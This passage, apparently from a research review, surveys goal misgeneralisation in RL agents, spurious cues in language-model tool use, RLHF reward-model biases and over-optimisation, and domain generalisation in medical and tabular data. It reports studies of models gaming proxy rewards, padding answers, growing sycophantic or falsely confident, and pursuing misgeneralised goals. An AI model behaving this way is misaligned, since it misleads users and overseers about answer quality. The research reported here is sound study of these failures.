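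The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often passed it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Later papers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them in a way that fits a different goal. "Goal" here is a description that helps predict what the agent does, and Koch and colleagues do not assume that the agent represents one internally.

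The reward was correct throughout, as it was for Ashton's simulated dog. But "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the training data could not distinguish between them. A more careful causal analysis of the same data would not have helped, since the coin was always at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As the share rose, the agents ignored the coin less often.

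The goal an agent learns can be arbitrary. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a red gem and a yellow star. It almost always went to the star. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so nothing in the task favoured colour.

In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Keys are a real cause of the reward, unlike position in CoinRun, so removing non-causal features would not prevent this failure. An extra key stops being useful when there are no chests left to open.

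### Average value and largest regret

Randomly placing the coin is a form of *domain randomisation*, which trains an agent to maximise its average reward over many environments drawn from a fixed distribution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how well domain randomisation protects against learning the wrong goal when the informative environments are rare.

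Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Real training rarely reaches the best average exactly, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of it, training could produce the corner-seeking mouse. In a target environment where 90% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere, that mouse could lose an average of 0.9 points per maze.

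The first theorem generalises this example. Call a maze *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short by more than C on the right one. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share in the target. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal in the target and falls short by more than βC on the right one, though the theorem does not show that it will.

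The alternative is to train for the smallest maximum regret. An adversary chooses the mazes where the current policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse seeks the corner, the adversary would always put the cheese somewhere else, which causes a regret of up to 1 point per maze. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best expected reward in every mix of mazes from the set.

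A mouse that sees the whole maze could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero falls short of the optimal return by at most ε in any maze, and by at most ε on average in any mix of them. As in the worst-case theorem for predictors, the guarantee covers only the stated set.

The theorem requires that the distinguishing mazes are available for training, that the reward is correct in them, and that the adversary finds the mazes with the highest regret. Nobody needs to know what the wrong goal is. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its shortfall. If the agent can't see the whole maze, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy could avoid. An adversary that minimised the mouse's score instead of maximising regret could keep choosing mazes that offer little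 reward to any policy, and training on those would not correct the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; the third was a version of keys and chests. Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the wrong goal in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. An earlier study of a modified CoinRun had found 2% to be enough, so there is evidently no share that is safe in general.

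Two existing training methods approximate the adversary. One stores levels on which the agent's regret was high and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, both still worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it was highly robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. When no training levels were distinguishing, it worked only if its edits could create such levels.

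In practice, the best achievable score is usually unknown, so the methods estimate it by the highest score the agent has reached on that level. In keys and chests, the agent seldom reaches a high score by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimated regret is misleading. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation. The advantage of using regret therefore depends on estimating it well, which in a hard task may require an agent that already plays well.

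### The lever, the door and the light

An agent may also be able to work out for itself which variables matter. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) describe an agent that pulls a lever to operate a door and earns a reward that depends on the door. A light shows the door's position but affects nothing. In the simulation, the door and the light are numbers between −1 and 1, and the light equals the door's position plus a little noise.

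Caron and colleagues trained three agents for 100 episodes each. SAC learns its policy directly from experience. MBPO also learns a model that predicts the next state and reward from everything it observes, and trains on experience simulated with that model. C-MBPO first uses statistical tests to find the causal parents of each variable, for example by testing whether the light still helps predict the reward once the door's position is known. It then fits a model that predicts each variable only from its causal parents, and trains on experience simulated with that model.

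With the light working normally, the agents earned similar rewards per episode: 18.6 for SAC, 18.6 for MBPO and 19.1 for C-MBPO. In a near shift, the researchers fixed the light at zero, as if it had broken. SAC's reward fell to 17.6 and MBPO's to 17.0, while C-MBPO's stayed at 19.1. In a far shift, they reversed the light, so that it showed the opposite of the door's position. SAC then earned 9.6 and MBPO 1.3. Caron and colleagues suggest that MBPO did worst because it used the light both in its policy and in the model that generated its practice data.

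In the nursery, the best prediction gave weight to greenness because it carried information about the soil, which was not recorded. The agents here observed the door's position exactly, and the best prediction of the reward from both readings gives no weight to the light. The ordinary agents probably relied on the light because the two readings were almost the same throughout training, which left little data to separate them. C-MBPO loses nothing by ignoring the light. The experiment is therefore an easy case for causal methods. It has one simulated task with two state variables and no hidden common causes, and the researchers shifted only the variable that the causal agent had learned to ignore.

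### Irrelevant cues and tool use

Language models that use tools can also pick up planted cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could call a web search, which helps with the factual questions, or a Python interpreter, which helps with the mathematics. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, so an unnecessary search was not penalised as long as the answer was right.

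In each training run, the researchers added one of three cues to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cues were text that looked like an entry number from a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affected whether a search was needed. After training, the researchers gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. Some problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in training.

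| Cue in training | DeepMath: searches with cue / without | GSM8K: searches with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Models trained without a cue searched at most 1.8 percentage points more often when they saw one, so most of the effect came from training. The effect did not always show in the answers. On GSM8K, the web-index cue lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, although the model searched on two problems in five. The answer-tag cue lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

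Yang and colleagues also varied how often the answer-tag cue coincided with search in training. At 50%, the cue carries no information about which tool to use.

| Share of cue-bearing training questions paired with search | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
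| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect nearly disappears between 80% and 70%. The linear model of the nursery has no such threshold, because it gives greenness some weight however weakly greenness correlates with soil. The evidence for the threshold comes from one cue and one run at each level, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether it would hold for other cues or longer training.

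The reverse experiment, which added cues resembling computer code to the mathematics problems, gave a different result. Unnecessary Python calls on factual questions containing these cues rose by at most about 5 percentage points, no more than in some models trained without a cue. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on mathematics.

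They then swapped the cues. Code-like cues on the factual questions increased searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned that task, so the cue apparently also has to suit the tool. Search-like cues on the mathematics problems did not clearly increase Python calls. These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others, because the two tasks differ in more than how well the model learned them. A cleaner test would follow one task and one cue through training and check whether the shortcut appears as accuracy rises.

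The remedy was to include the choice of tool in the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary. The agent earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for each unnecessary call. Searches on mathematics problems with a cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on GSM8K with the answer-tag cue rose from 81.6% to 91.8%. The designer doesn't need to know which cue the agent might pick up, but must know to supervise tool choice. The judge's verdict is also a new proxy, and 30 training steps gave the agent little time to find calls that the judge wrongly approves.

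## Experiments on reward models for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare a language model's answers, then fit a *reward model* that predicts their choices. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score, so the reward model is the proxy. Researchers planted the misleading cues in the experiments above, including the tags that led a language model to search needlessly, but people's choices contain such cues already.

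### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When a reward model scores one answer 1 point above another, it predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer will be chosen. A 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the model gives weight to any feature that helps predict those choices, whether or not it makes an answer better.

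Developers maximise the score in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to write high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The optimal new distribution is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

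Suppose a question has a long answer and a short one of equal quality. The starting model writes each half the time, and 57% of people pick the long one, so its fitted score is 0.28 higher. The optimal model then writes the long answer 94% of the time with τ = 0.1, and almost always with τ = 0.02.

Best-of-n sampling selects among answers the starting model would have written anyway, so long answers still tend to contain what they did before. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, and if the model learns to pad its answers, it breaks the link between length and content.

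### The gold score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens as the search gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Then they maximised the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell.

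They described the gold score with two curves. The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model's gold score is zero. For each reward model, α and β are fitted constants. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

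For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4. The researchers chose the first curve using data up to that point, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where d is 3.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty only stopped the optimisation earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

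The researchers give an example in which length and quality share a common cause. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the reward model gives weight to length, and maximising its score then produces longer answers that are no better. But they think the fall comes mainly from extremal failure, one of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the training data. The experiment did not separate the two causes, so it is weak evidence for confounding, though it is good evidence that optimising a learned reward can go too far. It also left out people's own errors, because any answer the gold model scored highly counted as good, even if the score was wrong.

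In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against several reward models and tested it on mathematics problems, where final answers can be checked. Before this training, the model got 66.9% right on average over two test sets. After training against a standard reward model, it averaged 67.8%, with a rise on the easier set and a fall on the harder one. After training against InfoRM, a reward model designed to filter out irrelevant information, it averaged 48.0%, even though the predicted reward had kept rising. Over-optimisation can therefore still be severe, but its severity depends on the reward model and on how long training lasts.

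### Length

The 57% in the example above is realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Arduin Findeis and colleagues that a preference for longer answers reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It also cites a finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew of this kind.

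*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a recent case in which the language model Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same question. The model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). With a rescaled reward that discouraged needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Ordinary GRPO at best roughly matched those gains, so the extra thousand tokens added little to the benchmark score.

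But length is sometimes a real sign of quality, because some questions need a long answer and covering more can make an answer better. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study by Yuyan Bu and colleagues of two corrections for length. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other gave length its own output in the reward model. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but the corrected models also predicted human choices less well overall. On questions where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The right weight for length thus varies by question, and setting it to zero everywhere discards useful information.

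Some current reward models are instead biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school-level mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average), and the same correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should rank each correct version above the wrong answer equally often. The oldest model favoured padding, and did no better than chance at ranking the unpadded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, ranked the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was padded.

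### Hedging and flattery

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and left the rest unchanged. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Optimising such a score would teach a language model to sound certain when it is wrong.

They correct the reward model by changing its internal activations. They average the activations over answers with the unwanted feature, subtract the average over answers without it, and scale the difference to length one to get a direction p. They then replace each activation h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component of h along p. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

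It did not work well for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the truth. No single direction captured that bias. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with signs of quality and with each other, so removing one direction may move the bias elsewhere.

Lamparth and colleagues found a correlation between length and flattery in 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person who described the conflict were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. Making answers shorter could therefore also make them more flattering, but the correlation does not establish that it would.

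### Two causal reward models

Most corrections need someone to name the bias first. Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, is meant to work without that. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. Training pursues several aims at once:

- The causal part should predict people's choices while keeping as little other information as possible.
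- The two parts together should allow a decoder to reconstruct the original representation.
- The non-causal part should be useless for predicting the choices. A second predictor learns to do so anyway, and training changes the representation to make that predictor fail.

On the mathematics problems, a language model trained against CausalRM got 74.0% of answers right, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. On five other sets of problems it got 89.6%, compared with 83.1% and 88.5%. CausalRM's reward also hardly varied with the length of a solution, while the other reward models mostly gave longer solutions lower scores.

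Yang and colleagues then planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Accuracy on the original kind of dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM. The cue, which they call sycophantic, is a fixed opening phrase and therefore much easier to isolate than flattery.

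The objective does not explain this success, because it encourages the model to put predictive spurious features in the part called causal. Suppose length, or the planted phrase, helps predict people's choices in the training data. If the non-causal part contains this feature, the second predictor succeeds, so training removes the feature from that part. The decoder still needs the feature for the reconstruction, and including it in the causal part improves the main prediction. The success may instead come from the limit on information, since InfoRM, which has such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points in the same test.

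Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when one can identify the hidden variables behind people's preferences. They assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each text. In the first version of the problem, a recorded label marks the suspected bias, such as the presence of a phrase, and the hidden variables independent of this label count as free of bias. They prove that one can recover the bias-free variables, up to a reversible recoding, if the text determines all the hidden variables and the spurious ones depend strongly enough on the label.

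The second version has no label and relies on differences between the people who make the comparisons. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If the weights vary enough, the method can identify which variables everyone uses. These are the genuine variables only if everyone uses all the genuine ones and no spurious variable influences everyone. Length may well break the second condition. If every annotator is somewhat impressed by long answers, the method treats length as a genuine preference.

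Ng and colleagues tested only the labelled version on text. In training, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers, then varied this association in the test data. Their method, CARD, had a worst-case accuracy of 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a test with shoe reviews, positive reviews in training mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. CARD's worst-case accuracy was 60%, while the ordinary model's was 31%, far below chance. The models in these tests were small, and CARD's advantage came more from avoiding spurious cues than from judging answers well.

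### Independence and intervention

In these two methods, "causal" refers to a statistical independence imposed during training. In CausalRM, one part of the representation must not predict people's choices. CARD penalises any dependence between the variables it keeps and the recorded label. Neither method changes one feature of an answer and asks people whether they still prefer it.

Requiring independence can also remove genuine causes. In the nursery, a rule that kept only variables independent of greenness would discard soil, a real cause of yield. Similarly, if informative answers tend to be longer, a method that keeps only what is independent of length loses part of their informativeness. Ng and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming that the genuine variables are independent of the label. That assumption is reasonable when someone has added a phrase at random, but it excludes the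 common-cause example from 2022.

Interventions are more common in the tests than in the methods. Fein and colleagues changed only the hedge, so they showed that hedging lowers the reward model's score. They didn't test whether hedging also makes an answer worse for people, and instead stated how an unbiased reward model should rank the answers. Testing this would require showing people pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

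Fokoué comes close to this by proposing to assign response templates at random, so that the format is set independently of the content. He wants to use the template as an instrumental variable, which requires it to affect preference only through the quality of the answer. A template that changes the format fails this condition, because readers may react to the format itself. But the same random assignment would directly measure how much format affects people's choices. Length is harder to test this way, because padding an answer and adding facts both make it longer but may have opposite effects on its quality.

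### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the optimised model worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one way this happens *reward bias substitution*. A developer usually estimates a bias on a fixed set of answers, subtracts it from the reward, and checks on similar answers that the bias is gone. The language model then optimises the corrected reward and produces different answers, in which features may be correlated differently.

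The theory uses normally distributed features. Suppose, for example, that the reward is length plus confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. With τ = 1, optimisation shifts each feature by its own weight plus the other feature's weight times the correlation between the two. The correction sets the weight on length to zero.

| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting model's answers | Average length, before and after the correction | Average confidence, before and after the correction |
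|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5, then −0.5 | 0.5, then 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0, then 0 | 1.0, then 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5, then 0.5 | 1.5, then 1.0 |

In the first row, long answers contain more hedges, so the reward for length had kept confidence low, and confidence doubles when the correction removes that reward. In the last row, the same correction reduces both biases. A check on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all three rows, because the reward model and the correction are identical.

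Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that statistics of fixed answers cannot determine what a correction will do after optimisation. They construct four starting models for which all these statistics are identical, even when they include the true reward. After optimisation, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case, improves the true reward but shifts another bias in the second, replaces the old bias with a new one in the third, and only makes the answers worse in the fourth. They also prove that the true reward and the average of every spurious feature are enough to distinguish these outcomes if they are measured on answers from the optimised models with and without the correction.

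They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO against one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Each column averages four runs.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 41% |
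| Confidence the model stated in those answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The model also got 56% of the factual questions right before any of this training, so the penalty, rather than RLHF itself, caused the drop in accuracy. The model's stated confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user objected, did not change significantly.

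Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation moved from length to confidence, because a length penalty removes hedges and reward models favour unhedged answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and it gives stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than of how it did so. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy, which the penalty may have caused in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward had come to depend more on stated confidence, or whether the model refused more questions. They used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the four runs with the largest penalty leave the accuracy uncertain, between 29% and 52%.

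A second experiment tested two published corrections for length on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers. One correction, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of reward against length over all questions and subtracts it. On general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best of 64 answers only involves comparing answers to the same question. Among those answers, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, mostly because the reward models now favoured short answers. For one reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

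Fein and colleagues' correction did better, reducing the correlation within questions for all five reward models on the general instructions. For four of them, the chosen answers also scored higher on a benchmark that adjusts for length. For the fifth, the corrected version won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected one. The experiment shows that a correction can pass a check on fixed answers and still fail, but not that another bias took over, because it did not measure confidence or flattery.

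Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve did show better results after optimisation, but did not report what happened to the biases they had not targeted. The recommendations are:

- Optimise a language model against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or a short training run, and measure the quality of its answers.
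- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, including the ones the correction did not target.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling τ.

A developer who follows this advice can claim only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. The theorem also assumes access to the true reward, and developers use reward models because they lack it. For some tasks, they can sample the true reward. In the length-penalty experiment, 1,000 factual questions with known answers were enough to reveal the loss of accuracy. For open-ended advice, they would have to return to human judges, whose own preference for length and flattery may have caused the problem.

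## Comparisons on changes that occurred in practice

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their image files and how ill their patients are, so a chest X-ray can contain unintended cues to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labelling software also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

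The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 for guessing).

| Training images | New images from the training hospitals | The other of the two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
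| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals seems to get much worse in Indiana because its pooled AUC at those hospitals, 0.931, is misleadingly high. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. In roughly three-quarters of the comparisons behind the pooled figure, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

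A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right, but most other parts of an image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network correctly classified every portable X-ray from Mount Sinai as coming from a ward or the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

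These figures don't show that using the hospital as a cue made predictions worse in Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals did better there than the other two, perhaps because it had seen more images. To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the gain at the training hospitals clearly didn't carry over to Indiana.

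Newer medical models still pick up such cues. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined large pretrained models that turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers. It tested whether an image's medical centre could be identified from the three images with the most similar numbers, and concluded that the models are not robust to differences between centres. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to healthy chest X-rays. This changed the predicted probability of all the other diseases in every diagnostic model tested. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because diseases occur together, but fluid in the lungs should have little effect on the predicted probability of a hernia.

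### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Developers could try to remove such cues with methods designed for new environments, such as IRM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine algorithms on the seven image collections in its DomainBed test suite. One collection has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and researchers train a model on some of these styles and test it on another. With careful tuning, ordinary training matched the best results on all seven collections. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that the gains in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent testing.

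In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on medical data, testing seven specialised methods against ordinary training. They trained on two collections of American chest X-rays and tested on one from outside the United States. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.718 for pneumonia, while a network trained on the foreign hospital's own images reached 0.841, so the shift was real. The best specialised method, CORAL, reached 0.756, but this gain was smaller than the variation of about 0.05 between runs of ordinary training. When the task was to detect eight conditions at once, none of the seven methods clearly beat ordinary training, and two did much worse.

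The researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care, training on three regions of the United States and testing on the South. Ordinary training did as well as a model trained on southern patients, so there was no harmful shift to correct. They then created one by adding a column that copied the outcome with some errors. The column was wrong 10% of the time on average in the training regions and 90% of the time in the South. Adding it cut the AUC of ordinary training from 0.879 to 0.305, which is worse than guessing, and the best specialised method reached only 0.400. When the column was wrong 30% of the time in training, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.694 and the best specialised method 0.726. The specialised methods therefore helped noticeably only when the added correlation was extreme, and even then they recovered only a small part of the loss.

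These methods may have failed to find the causal features, so a more direct test is to have people choose those features and train ordinary models on them alone.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks, such as whether a person has diabetes, earns a high income, votes or dies in hospital. The data were tables with readable columns such as age and education, so they could consult medical and social research on what affects each outcome. They sorted the columns into overlapping sets:

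- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them. For diabetes, these were sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past.
- *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
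- *Anti-causal* features are effects of the outcome. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, and its cost encourages people to get health insurance.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

The records for each task were divided into domains, and most of these divisions came from the TableShift benchmark. For diabetes, the domains were groups defined by race. Nastl and Hardt trained and tuned models on part of the records from the training domains, then tested them on the remaining records from those domains and on the records from a held-out domain. They tried many kinds of model, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

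In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as models that used only the smaller set of causal features. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

In seven tasks, models that used all features lost significantly less accuracy when moved to a new domain than models that used only causal features. The causal model lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where it predicted the most common outcome. Models that used only anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction inside the training domains, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly outside them. Yet adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy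 outside the training domains in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and four other methods motivated by causality, on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None of them beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data did no better, and usually found no causes. One of them classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more likely a result.

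The researchers surely sorted some features wrongly, so they checked whether these mistakes could explain the results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for every task. Almost no subset did significantly better than the full set outside the training domains. The exceptions were all in a task that predicts whether a student answers a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill surely affects whether the student answers correctly, so these exceptions are not evidence in favour of the causal predictors.

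### Why the extra features helped

Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in both. The most accurate classifier in one domain is then also the most accurate in the other, and removing features can't make it more accurate. Nastl and Hardt suggest a condition like this as a starting point for explaining their results.

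Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, used Nastl and Hardt's plots to check how stable each feature's relationship with the outcome was between domains. They chose income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where causal features had done worst compared with all features. For many non-causal features, the relationship had changed little or not at all. Some of the largest changes were in features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth for income, and age for public health insurance.

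Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either these features are not causes or unrecorded variables confound them. Another possibility is that a feature's effect depends on some other variable. Its relationship with the outcome then changes whenever that variable becomes more or less common, as treatment A's cure rate did when the share of young patients changed. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Under any of these explanations, the features treated as causes lack the stable relationship with the outcome that the worst-case theorem requires. The study therefore shows little about how a complete set of causes would perform, but a practitioner choosing columns from a real table will rarely have one.

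To show when causal features win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

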